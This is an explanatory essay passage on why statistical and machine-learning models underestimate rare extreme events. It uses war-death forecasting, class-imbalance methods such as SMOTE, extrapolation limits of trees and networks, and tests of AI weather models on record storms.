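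*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of this estimate at about 0.61/n. For 95 wars, that means a typical error of up to 8 percentage points. An error that size is tolerable for an estimate of 13 per cent, but too large to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. More data does not always fix this. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator gets the missing probability right in relative terms for every distribution, even as the sample grows without limit.

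The estimate also depends on how the analyst classifies the wars. A historian who treats every war as unique gets 100 per cent, while one who divides them into wars over territory and all others gets zero. Even with a sensible classification, the estimate gives only the total probability of all new kinds of war, not what a new kind would be or how many people it would kill.

### Biases that a longer record would not cure

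The recorded wars are a biased sample and are not all measured correctly, but the arithmetic so far assumes a fair sample and correct measurements. Some of these errors would remain no matter how long the record was.

The disputes that Okamoto and colleagues study are overt by definition, so the data omit any operation that stays secret. Governments also classify much of what they know about the cases that are included. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) lists classification, legal limits, corrupted data and spoofing by an adversary's AI among the reasons there is often too little data to avoid a surprise. He still expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts, which suggests that the gaps matter most for events someone has a reason to hide.

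Deception distorts the numbers that do get published. In September 2022 Russia's defence minister put Russian military deaths in Ukraine at 5,937, while Ukraine's defence ministry put them at 55,510. Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, combined 4,609 reports of losses from both sides and from outsiders, and estimated how far each group of sources tended to err. They estimated that 31,532 Russian soldiers had died by the date of the Russian announcement. They found that Russian sources reported about three deaths for every ten Russian soldiers killed, and overstated Ukrainian military deaths by a factor of 4.3. Some of this bias may be honest error, which their method can't distinguish from lying.

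Their work also shows that statisticians can partly correct for such biases when several sources with different interests cover the same war, but the corrected estimates still have wide margins of error. After a year of fighting, the 95 per cent interval for Russian military deaths ran from 38,670 to 139,772. If only one side in a war published figures, statisticians would have little to compare them with.

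A conflict enters the interstate war data only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the 95 wars in the data exclude the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which could have become a nuclear war. A wider dataset that includes disputes short of war would contain the crisis, but as a case that ended without war. Suppose three crises each had a one in ten chance of becoming a nuclear war. The probability that none of them did would be 0.9³, or 73 per cent. If none did, a model trained on the outcomes would have three examples of harmless crises and no record of how dangerous each had been. A war that killed everyone could never appear in any record, because nobody would be left to write it down.

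Uneven reporting of deaths may instead exaggerate the tail. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) surveyed 13 of the people who compile the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a widely used record of violent events. These compilers think that the true toll is about double the recorded figure when an event has one recorded death, but only about 30 per cent higher when it has 100. For events with more than 23,000 recorded deaths, they think that the record is slightly too high on average. If they are right, an event with 100 recorded deaths may be only about 65 times as deadly as an event with one, so the tail looks heavier than it is.

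Small events are also more likely to be missing altogether. A study of Afghanistan in 2008, cited by Vesco and colleagues, found that international news covered only 28.5 per cent of the deadly attacks that insurgents initiated. When small events are missing, large ones make up too great a share of the record.

The gaps follow a pattern, which is the more serious problem for a model. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) stress that these biases vary with a country's political regime, the remoteness of the place and the spread of mobile phones, so a larger sample would not average them out. A model might learn that phone coverage predicts violence when that coverage partly determines which violence journalists hear about. Researchers disagree about how much of the observed link this explains, since one reanalysis found that the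 link persists among high-casualty events, which reporters seldom miss.

Reporting delays add another error for anyone forecasting in real time. Razakason and colleagues downloaded weekly versions of the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED). For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the version of 30 June listed 445 events in Africa, while the December version listed 870. A model trained on completed records but run on the latest ones could treat this lag as a fall in violence. Deadlier events do tend to enter the data sooner. Delays also matter much less for studies of past wars, because the late reports have since been added.

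Battle deaths are also hard to compare across centuries. Fazal (2014), in *Dead Wrong?*, points out that better medical care has made battle wounds more survivable, so war has become less fatal but not necessarily less frequent. A conflict with 1,000 battle deaths today probably involves many more wounded than one with 1,000 deaths in 1820, as an article in Good Authority explains. A threshold of 1,000 battle deaths therefore excludes some modern conflicts that would have counted as wars two centuries ago.

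For earlier periods, the choice of what counts as one war affects the tail. Cirillo and Taleb note that historians group many separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War, which creates very large conflicts that may never have existed as single events. They split any conflict longer than 25 years, but concede that the cut-off is arbitrary. Some death tolls are also little better than guesses. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million, and they think the true number could be a tenth of that. Such errors have little effect on their tail estimate because it depends on the logarithms of sizes, in which a factor of ten is a modest change, but they can have a larger effect on a model that learns from the individual cases.

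### More data per war is not more wars

The shortage of data may be temporary, since modern armies record almost everything. Vasankari (2026) argues in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, that data are both the main constraint on military AI and the greatest opportunity for improving it. Ukraine, the leading example, agreed in August 2026 to give Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a government platform for training military AI. The platform holds more than five million annotated frames from the battlefield, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

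This solves the problem for some tasks. Models trained on the platform recognise tanks, artillery and drones, and each frame is a new example of what a tank looks like. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites a Ukrainian defence ministry figure that the models help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. More sensors can also reduce some of the biases described above, because a camera records a burning vehicle regardless of what either side reports.

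But the whole war in Ukraine counts as one case when estimating how large wars become. In the running example, perfect information about all 95 wars would leave the chance that none exceeded 10 million deaths at 0.38, because the formula includes the number of wars but not how well they were measured.

Detailed data could still help indirectly. A model that learned how fighting escalates from day to day might be able to simulate wars larger than any on record, as the escalation study discussed earlier did with yearly data. But observations from the same war resemble one another because they share the same governments, terrain and weapons. If any two observations from a war have a correlation of ρ, then even an unlimited number of them can estimate an average across wars no more precisely than 1/ρ independent observations would. With a correlation of only 0.1, five million frames from one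 war are worth at most ten independent cases for this purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue more broadly in *Prediction and Judgment* that easier prediction makes good data more valuable, and that war may not supply it.

There are few ways to enlarge the sample of wars. Waiting for the number of interstate wars to double to 190 would take about 180 years, and a record of that size would still have a 15 per cent chance of containing no war with more than 10 million deaths. Going further back in history adds cases sooner, but those wars are the worst measured and the least like modern ones.

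Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, found the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where attacks change quickly. They report in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* that when data must be recent to be useful, there is less to train on, which limits how well a model can perform. A modeller who wanted only wars from the nuclear age would have the 38 interstate wars since 1946. Even if wars above 10 million deaths were as likely as in the running example, the probability of finding none in a record of 38 would be 0.68.

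## How training discounts rare cases that are in the data

Outbreaks of violence are far more common than world wars, so most records contain some, but a model may still make little use of them. Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 country-months (one country in one month) and violence breaks out in 20 of them. A model that always predicts "no outbreak" is right 99.8 per cent of the time without ever warning of an outbreak.

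The same problem occurs in medical data. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of methods for unbalanced data, describe a mammography dataset on which always predicting the more common class is right 97.68 per cent of the time. A trained decision tree had slightly lower accuracy, about 97 per cent.

### Why a good warning rule can look bad

Suppose a rule flags 200 of the 10,000 country-months and catches 10 of the 20 outbreaks. The risk in a flagged month is 5 per cent, or 25 times the average, which would make the rule very useful. But it produces 190 false alarms and misses 10 outbreaks. That makes 200 errors, whereas never warning produces only 20. An algorithm that minimised the number of errors would therefore reject the rule.

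Most modern models output probabilities instead, and developers often train them on the log loss. If a model gives an outbreak the probability p, its log loss is −ln(p) when the outbreak happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Giving every month the average risk of 0.2 per cent produces a total loss of about 144. Using the rule to give flagged months 5 per cent and the others 0.1 per cent cuts the total to about 119, so an averaged loss can still reflect how well a model predicts rare events.

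A probability of 5 per cent is still low, but it is correct, because 19 out of 20 flagged months stay peaceful. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Software often turns probabilities into yes-or-no predictions with a threshold of 50 per cent, and at that threshold a calibrated model would never warn of an outbreak. The probability is low because many peaceful months look just like the dangerous ones, and only better inputs could separate them.

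A threshold of 50 per cent makes sense if a missed outbreak is as harmful as a false alarm. If it is C times as harmful, the threshold that minimises expected harm is 1/(1 + C). With C at 49, the threshold is 2 per cent and all the flagged months trigger an alarm.

Training discounts rare cases more when the model is too simple to fit every case. If 1 per cent of cases have extreme inputs, such as exceptionally large troop movements, getting all of them wrong adds at most one percentage point to the error rate, so the algorithm may choose a function that suits the other 99 per cent. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, explain that a model with the lowest average error is not guaranteed to do well on extreme cases, because errors on those cases have a negligible effect on the average. Training only on extreme cases avoids this problem but may leave too few cases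 to learn from. The error bounds they review typically shrink with the square root of the number of extreme cases, so a bound based on 100 cases is about ten times as wide as one based on 10,000.

### Log-transformed death counts

Training can also discount rare cases in models that predict the number of deaths. According to *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024), about 86.7 per cent of country-months between 2000 and 2022 had no deaths from conflicts involving a state, while the top 1 per cent had nearly 75 per cent of all the deaths. Forecasters often train models to predict log(1 + y) instead of the number of deaths, y. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), von der Maase describes this as established practice and notes that it reduces the impact of extreme outliers.

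Training a model on log(1 + y) instead of y, the number of deaths in a month, can greatly lower its forecasts. Suppose that a country has 99 months with no deaths and one month with 10,000, and that the model has to give the same forecast for every month. If training minimises the squared error in y, the best forecast is the average, 100 deaths a month. If training minimises the squared error in log(1 + y), the best forecast is the average of log(1 + y), which is ln(10,001)/100, or about 0.092. Converting this back into deaths gives e^0.092 − 1, or about 0.1 a month, which is a thousand times lower than the true average. If the violent month had killed a million people, the true average would have risen to 10,000 a month, but the log-based forecast would have risen only to 0.15.

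Forecasters have a good reason to accept this. With raw counts and a forecast of 100, the one violent month contributes 99 per cent of the total squared error, so a single case would largely decide the fit. Another sample from the same country might contain no such month, or one ten times as bad. Taking logs makes training much more stable, but only because the case that matters most then has almost no influence on the fit.

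The harm from the log transformation depends on how much uncertainty remains given the model's inputs. If a war already in progress is equally likely to kill 1,000 or 4,000 people next month, the log-based forecast is about 2,000 and the true average is 2,500, a tolerable gap. The gap is much larger for a peaceful country at risk of war, where the possible outcomes run from zero to many thousands, so the transformation does the most damage to forecasts of outbreaks.

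Adding 1 before taking the log is also an arbitrary choice. If we record the same deaths in thousands and then add 1, the forecast rises from 0.1 deaths a month to about 24. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves a related result about estimating the effect of a treatment or policy. When some outcomes are zero and the treatment changes how many are zero, estimates based on such transformations depend arbitrarily on the units.

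The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), an academic forecasting project, used a logged target in its first forecasting competition and dropped it for the second. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) explain that the choice of constant to add before taking the log makes a difference because the vast majority of cases are zero. They expect scoring on raw counts to reward models that are "willing to inch up away from 0".

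Even a correct average can hide the risk of a large death toll, because a 60 per cent chance of two deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 both average 1.2 deaths. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked contestants for a full distribution of possible death tolls. Von der Maase takes a similar approach with HydraNet, a neural network. It estimates the probability of violence separately from its magnitude and generates many possible outcomes for each place. In the example of the 100 months, separate estimates of a 1 per cent probability and a size of 10,000 would preserve the information lost in a single forecast of 0.1.

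### King and Zeng on rare wars

In the classic work on rare events in this field, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) assembled a dataset on war covering every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of its 303,814 observations, or 0.34 per cent, were of pairs at war. Most of the others were of pairs that have little to do with each other, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia.

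Logistic regression, the standard method for such data, multiplies each input by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the results to a constant, called the intercept. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of war, which are the probability of war divided by the probability of peace. King and Zeng showed that when the data contain few wars, the method tends to underestimate the probability of war.

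Their intuitive explanation starts with a single input, such as tension between two countries, that is usually higher before wars. Hundreds of thousands of peaceful cases show very precisely how high tension can rise without a war. A handful of wars gives a poor estimate of how low tension can be when a war starts, and that estimate tends to be too high, because the lowest value in a sample can't be below the lowest possible value. The line between war and peace therefore ends up at too high a level of tension.

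For a simple model with one input whose coefficient is fixed at 1, they derive an approximate formula for the bias in the intercept:

bias ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

Here n is the number of cases and π̄ is the average probability of the event. When events are rare, the bias is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 20 outbreaks in 10,000 country-months, it is about −0.025, which lowers a small probability by about 2.5 per cent, for example from 0.2 per cent to 0.195 per cent. With five outbreaks it lowers the probability by about 10 per cent, and with 1,042 wars by only about 0.05 per cent. Models with many inputs can have larger biases, and in some of King and Zeng's simulations they were as large as effects other researchers had published.

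Treating the estimated coefficients as exact causes a separate error. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 0.2 per cent, but the log-odds are equally likely to be one unit higher or one unit lower. The risk is then either 0.54 or 0.07 per cent, which averages 0.31 per cent, about 1.5 times the best estimate. King and Zeng recommend averaging over this uncertainty.

These corrections are worth making when events are very few, but the errors they fix can't explain why models miss most wars. A standard logistic regression with an intercept gives its training cases probabilities that add up to the number of events among them, so it can underestimate the risk in some of those cases but not in all of them at once.

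Their advice on collecting data has probably mattered more. Since wars carry much more information than peaceful cases, researchers can collect all the wars and only a small random sample of the rest. King and Zeng suggest that collecting more than about two to five times as many peaceful cases as wars seldom helps much. For their own dataset, that means keeping at most about 2 per cent of the observations. Researchers could spend the savings on better inputs, such as how leaders saw each other's intentions, which are too expensive to measure 300,000 times.

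A model fitted to such a sample greatly overestimates the risk of war, because war is much more common in the sample than in the world. For logistic regression, the remedy is to subtract a number from the intercept:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

In this formula τ is the true share of cases at war and ȳ is their share in the sample. If the sample contains all 1,042 wars and an equal number of peaceful cases, ȳ is 0.5 and the number to subtract is ln(291), or about 5.67. A pair of countries with a 90 per cent risk in the uncorrected model has a risk of about 3 per cent after the correction. The other coefficients need no correction if the model has the right form and the researcher sampled the peaceful cases at random.

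The alternative is to give each peaceful case in the sample more weight, so that together they count as much as they do in the world. Weighting is less precise if the model has the right form, but it can work better if the form is wrong and the sample is large. King and Zeng usually prefer it because social scientists rarely know the right form.

### Reweighting and resampling

Machine learning researchers often use weights for the opposite purpose, to make rare events count for more than their actual frequency would. In the example with 20 outbreaks, multiplying the loss on each outbreak by 499 gives the outbreaks the same total weight as the 9,980 peaceful months. Oversampling has much the same effect by copying rare cases, and undersampling by discarding common ones. A popular method called SMOTE creates artificial rare cases. It takes a real rare case, picks one of its nearest neighbours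 among the other rare cases, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them.

All of these methods change the predicted probabilities. A weight of 499 multiplies the predicted odds of an outbreak by 499, which raises the probability from 5 per cent to 96 per cent in flagged months and from 0.1 per cent to 34 per cent in the others. The model now warns about flagged months at the usual threshold of 50 per cent, but it still ranks the cases in the same order. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.2 per cent would have given the same warnings.

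Real models are more complicated, so weighting could in principle help them learn a better ranking. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues tested this in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), using ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained several kinds of model on the original data and again after balancing the two classes by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. They measured ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Balancing did not improve ROC-AUC overall, and the typical change was between −0.002 and −0.01.

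The predicted probabilities got much worse. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 per cent of the people in the dataset had, the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.83 after undersampling, but the average squared error (the Brier score) rose from 0.027 to 0.184. The calibration intercept, which shows how far the predicted log-odds are from the right level, moved by 3.22. King and Zeng's formula gives a shift of ln(96/4), or 3.18, so in this case balancing the classes explains nearly all of the change in level.

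A simple correction does not always work so well. SMOTE in particular often distorted the spread of the predictions as well as their average level, and in simulations that Intharah and colleagues review, recalibrating the model afterwards could not always correct the distortion. Undersampling can also discard useful information. In the medical study's dataset with the fewest events, which had fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, undersampling cut the ROC-AUC from 0.73 to 0.65.

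Thousands of papers still use these methods, partly because of how researchers measure success. Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison using the G-mean, which combines the shares of events and non-events that a model classifies correctly. SMOTE beat doing nothing in 83.5 per cent of their tests on the G-mean, but in only 49.7 per cent on ROC-AUC. We would expect this if SMOTE mostly shifts the threshold. For random forests and gradient boosting, two strong kinds of model, tuning the threshold alone gave a better G-mean than SMOTE did. Researchers also tend to judge their own methods generously, and 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a new method reported that it was the best overall.

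Resampling seems to help weaker models, but the benefit tends to disappear with stronger ones. In an independent benchmark on 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Intharah and colleagues also tried SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, and it worsened both the ranking and the probabilities.

Developers of deep neural networks more often adjust the loss. The focal loss, for example, gives less weight to cases that the network already classifies easily, which are mostly common ones. Other methods adjust the network's outputs for how common each class is. Intharah and colleagues describe an influential finding that networks learn useful features at least as well from the original data as from balanced data, and that only the last stage, which turns features into a decision, benefits from balancing.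 However, training on the original data does not guarantee good probabilities, because deep networks trained on very unequal classes tend to be overconfident.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to war. The rarest outcome in the medical study occurred in 1.9 per cent of cases, more than five times the rate of war in King and Zeng's data. In *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) found that not rebalancing the data was competitive on most of their 13 datasets, but when they made the rare class rarer, one of their modified versions of SMOTE was among the best methods. Someone forecasting outbreaks of war could reasonably test such a method, as long as they also compared it with a model with a tuned threshold.

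These methods also give every outbreak the same weight, whether it is a border clash or the start of a world war. Weighting cases by the number of deaths instead would again make the fit depend on a few cases. In the data from 2000 to 2022, the deadliest 1 per cent of country-months would get about three quarters of the weight. In *Variational Disentanglement for Rare Event Modeling*, Xiu, Tao and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that badly chosen weights can make training unstable in importance sampling, which draws some cases more often and then corrects for it.

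### Why weights cannot replace missing cases

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that when events are very rare, the error in a logistic regression's coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not of the total number of cases. A researcher with 20 outbreaks of war in 10,000 country-months would need about 80 outbreaks to halve the error, and adding a million peaceful months would barely help. Wang also shows that discarding most of the peaceful cases may not reduce precision, provided that many more of them remain than events. Copying the existing events is not equivalent to observing new ones, and it can reduce precision.

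SMOTE creates new artificial cases, but it does not get around this limit because each one lies between two recorded cases. If the largest mobilisation before any recorded war involved 500,000 troops, SMOTE cannot create a case with 600,000. Sakho and colleagues prove that the artificial cases cannot fall outside the region that the real ones span, and that with the usual settings they become near-copies of real ones as the dataset grows.

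If the record contains no examples of an event, such as a nuclear war between great powers, there is nothing to weight, copy or interpolate. A logistic regression trained to predict such a war would fit its data best by assigning every case a probability as close to zero as possible.

King and Zeng's formula lets an analyst bring in one piece of outside knowledge, because τ need not come from the training data. An analyst who thinks wars are twice as likely as the record suggests can enter twice the recorded rate, which roughly doubles every small probability. But the ranking stays the same, so the analyst can't use the correction to find a dangerous kind of crisis that the model misses.

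## What a model predicts beyond the largest event it has seen

The loss depends only on past cases, so two functions that agree on all of them have the same loss, even if they differ enormously elsewhere. The form of the function therefore determines what a model predicts for a war larger than any on record, because the data can't. Stadelmann and colleagues call this predetermined part of a model its inductive bias and note that no learning, including human learning, is possible without one.

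### Trees and networks outside their data

Suppose a model predicts next month's deaths in a war from this month's. No month in its training data had more than 10,000 deaths, but this month 50,000 people died.

A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 5,000 people died this month, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases with the same answers. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so if the largest outcome in the training data is 10,000 deaths, the tree predicts at most 10,000 for next month. A random forest averages many trees and has the same limit. Gradient boosting adds trees together, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, so it can predict somewhat more than the largest outcome in the data. But like a single tree, it makes the same prediction when 50,000 people died this month as for any other number above the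 highest cutoff in its questions.

Many neural networks fit the data with straight lines joined together, and the outermost line continues beyond the data. If such a network predicts 4,000 deaths after a month with 5,000, and 8,000 after a month with 10,000, it may predict 40,000 after a month with 50,000. This is more sensible than the tree's prediction only if large wars behave like smaller ones. Networks built from S-shaped curves make predictions that level off instead.

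If the developer trains the network to predict the logarithm of deaths, as conflict forecasters often do, a straight line in the logarithm becomes an exponential curve in deaths. A prediction that doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 as this month's deaths rise from 5,000 to 10,000 will double eight more times by 50,000, reaching about 2 million. So models that agree at 5,000 and 10,000 deaths can predict anything from under 10,000 to about 2 million at 50,000. More data on months below 10,000 deaths would improve the fit there, but the prediction at 50,000 would still depend on the model's form.

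### Generators and light-tailed noise

A generator is a model that turns random numbers into artificial cases. A forecaster could use one to simulate thousands of possible wars, hoping that some would be larger than any in the record. Most generators start from noise that follows a normal distribution, which has a very light tail. Call the noise z and the size of the simulated war G(z). If G never changes by more than K for each unit of z, then

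|G(z) − G(0)| ≤ K·|z|

and therefore

P(|G(z)| > x) ≤ P(|z| > (x − |G(0)|)/K)

The right-hand side is the tail of the noise stretched by a factor of K. A light tail stays light when stretched, so the generator can't produce a heavy one. Any network made of finitely many straight pieces has such a K, given by the slope of its steepest piece. Applying the network several times in a row, as some generators do, makes K larger but still finite.

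In the running example, one war in 10 exceeds 100,000 deaths, one in 100 exceeds ten million, and one in 1,000 exceeds a billion. Standard normal noise exceeds 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09 with the same probabilities. To reproduce these probabilities, a generator's output has to rise by about 9.5 million deaths per unit of noise between 1.28 and 2.33, and by about 1.3 billion per unit between 2.33 and 3.09. If its slope never exceeded 9.5 million, a war with a billion deaths would require noise more than 100 standard deviations from the mean, which will never happen.

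A developer can avoid the limit by feeding the generator heavy-tailed noise or by having it produce the logarithm of the size. With normal noise, though, the second method gives at most a lognormal-like tail, not a power law.

The limit is less strict for war than it sounds, because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, and a generator with a steep enough slope could match the true distribution up to that size. In practice, though, nothing in training makes the slope that steep where there are no cases. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, trained a generator on half a year of detailed rainfall maps of the United States and used it to produce 25 years of new ones. The distribution of the highest rainfall on each generated map had far too thin a tail. The tail grew heavier with 2.5 and then 10 years of training data, but it fell at the right rate only with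 all 25 years.

### Chang and Sapsis's theorem

The same paper, first released in October 2025, contains a theorem about models trained without any extreme cases. It treats the outcome y as a function of the inputs x. The extreme set, E, contains all the inputs for which the outcome reaches some high threshold, and a new case falls in E with probability at most δ. The theorem applies when the number of training cases, n, is small enough:

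n ≤ ln p / ln(1 − δ)

This is the earlier calculation of the chance that a record misses the largest wars, solved for the length of the record. It guarantees that, with probability at least p, the training data contain no case from E.

The theorem covers what Chang and Sapsis call data-consistent estimators, which are models that do better where they had data than where they had none. To make this exact, let A be the part of the model's average error, y − ŷ, that comes from inputs in E, and let B be the part that comes from all other inputs. Errors in opposite directions cancel within each part. A model is data-consistent if, whenever its training data contain no case from E,

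|B| ≤ C·|A|, with C < 1

The conclusion concerns the distance between the true distribution of outcomes and the distribution of the model's predictions. Chang and Sapsis use the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁. If we picture each distribution as a heap of sand, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. With probability at least p,

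W₁ ≥ (1 − C)·|A|

The bound follows from the definition. The distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their means. Here that difference is |A + B|, which is at least |A| − |B|. By the definition, |A| − |B| is at least (1 − C)·|A|.

The short proof relies mostly on the definition. Chang and Sapsis assume, rather than prove, that a model's errors on extremes absent from its training data outweigh all its other errors, and they derive what follows for the distribution. A model that extrapolated perfectly would have an A of zero, so the definition would exclude it unless its remaining errors happened to cancel exactly. They treat the value of C for general kinds of model as beyond the scope of the paper, but argue that it should be below 1 because that is the situation they set out to study.

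For a tree and a very heavy tail, however, we can derive the assumption. In the running example, cut off at eight billion deaths, wars above ten million deaths contribute about 2.7 million to the true mean of 2.8 million deaths per war. If the training record contains no such war, the tree predicts at most ten million deaths for each of them. These wars are only 1 per cent of the total, so those predictions add at most 100,000 to the tree's mean, and A is at least 2.6 million. The smaller wars contribute about 100,000 to the true mean, so even if the tree predicted no deaths in any of them, B would be only 100,000. In that case C would be about 0.04 and W₁ would be at least 2.5 million deaths per war, nearly as large as the true mean. To break the assumption, the tree would have to predict about 27 times as many deaths in the average smaller war as actually occur.

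A neural network has no such ceiling, so only testing can show whether its errors on extremes dominate. In a small demonstration, Chang and Sapsis trained a network on 100 points from a surface with a narrow peak, leaving out every point near the peak. The network fitted the rest of the surface well but missed the peak entirely. However, no model could have located the peak from those points, because they held no trace of it. Cases where large events follow the same rules as small ones are harder to judge, because a model could learn the rules from the small events and apply them to the large ones.

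### Removing the strongest cyclones

Tropical cyclones are a good test of that possibility. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. The model is usually trained on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

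Meteorologists grade these storms from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower central pressure. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. Two further versions left out strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each version and five on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

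The networks trained on the full data and those trained on the control version forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong storms failed. In their forecasts, strengthening slowed sharply as a storm approached 988 hectopascals, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that had already passed 988, these networks predicted it would weaken.

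In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by about 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of the storm with each version of the model, varying the network and the exact starting conditions. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, although about a day late. The forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms never exceeded Category 3, and nothing in them indicated an error.

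Standard scores did not reveal the failure either. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Paths are easier to predict because they depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The reduced data still contained many very low pressures from winter storms outside the tropics, but these storms did not help. They draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted strengthening in all 13 Category 5 storms there, and for 3 of them did about as well as the networks trained on full data. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic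 storms also did much better than those trained without any strong tropical storms.

Of the strong storms that Sun and colleagues removed in the global version, about half were in the western Pacific and about 9 per cent in the North Atlantic. The networks that lacked one ocean's storms therefore still had roughly half or more of all the strong storms, so their performance does not show that a network can learn from a handful of examples.

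The experiment also casts doubt on whether teaching the network more physics would solve the problem. In a real cyclone, the pressure force pushing air inward nearly balances the forces pushing it outward. None of the networks reproduced this balance near the centre of the storm, and training on strong storms did not improve it. The lack of strong storms in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the failure to reproduce this balance. Sun and colleagues tested only one model, chosen partly because it took little compute to retrain, but they expect the result to apply to others that learn in the same way.

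### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests three existing AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, without retraining them. It compares them with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which calculates the weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The paper defines a record as a value beyond any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can count many times because it covers many points on the map.

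Across all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES in most comparisons, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records, and different models often missed the same ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. A model whose predictions were capped at the old record would show this pattern, because each degree beyond the record would add a degree of error. HRES had much less of this bias.

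Choosing cases by their outcome can produce misleading comparisons, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicted a heat record every day would score well if it were tested only on days when records occurred. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on cases in which the forecasts predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and scored them for false alarms as well as misses. HRES still performed best in these comparisons.

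Part of the AI models' weakness may come from their loss function rather than from extrapolation. All three make a single prediction and are trained on measures such as squared error, which favour the average of the possible outcomes over the extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer models, which generate many possible outcomes, but expect them to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. The pattern also has exceptions, as when GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

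*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer kind of model on cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, and it also located the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But the peak winds on its weather maps were too weak, while the physics-based system's average error in peak wind was below 10 per cent.

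FGN had clearly learned more than the average weather, because it also captured much of the relationship between wind and pressure in storms. Stronger winds go with lower central pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked winds and pressures separately and found a correlation between the ranks of −0.83 in FGN's storms and −0.88 in the reference data. A model can therefore get the relationship between two quantities nearly right and still make both too mild. However, these were ordinary test storms, and nobody had removed comparable storms from the training data.

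### DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

DeepMind's later results may seem to overturn these findings. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its cyclone model's three-day forecasts of position, strength and size are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana.

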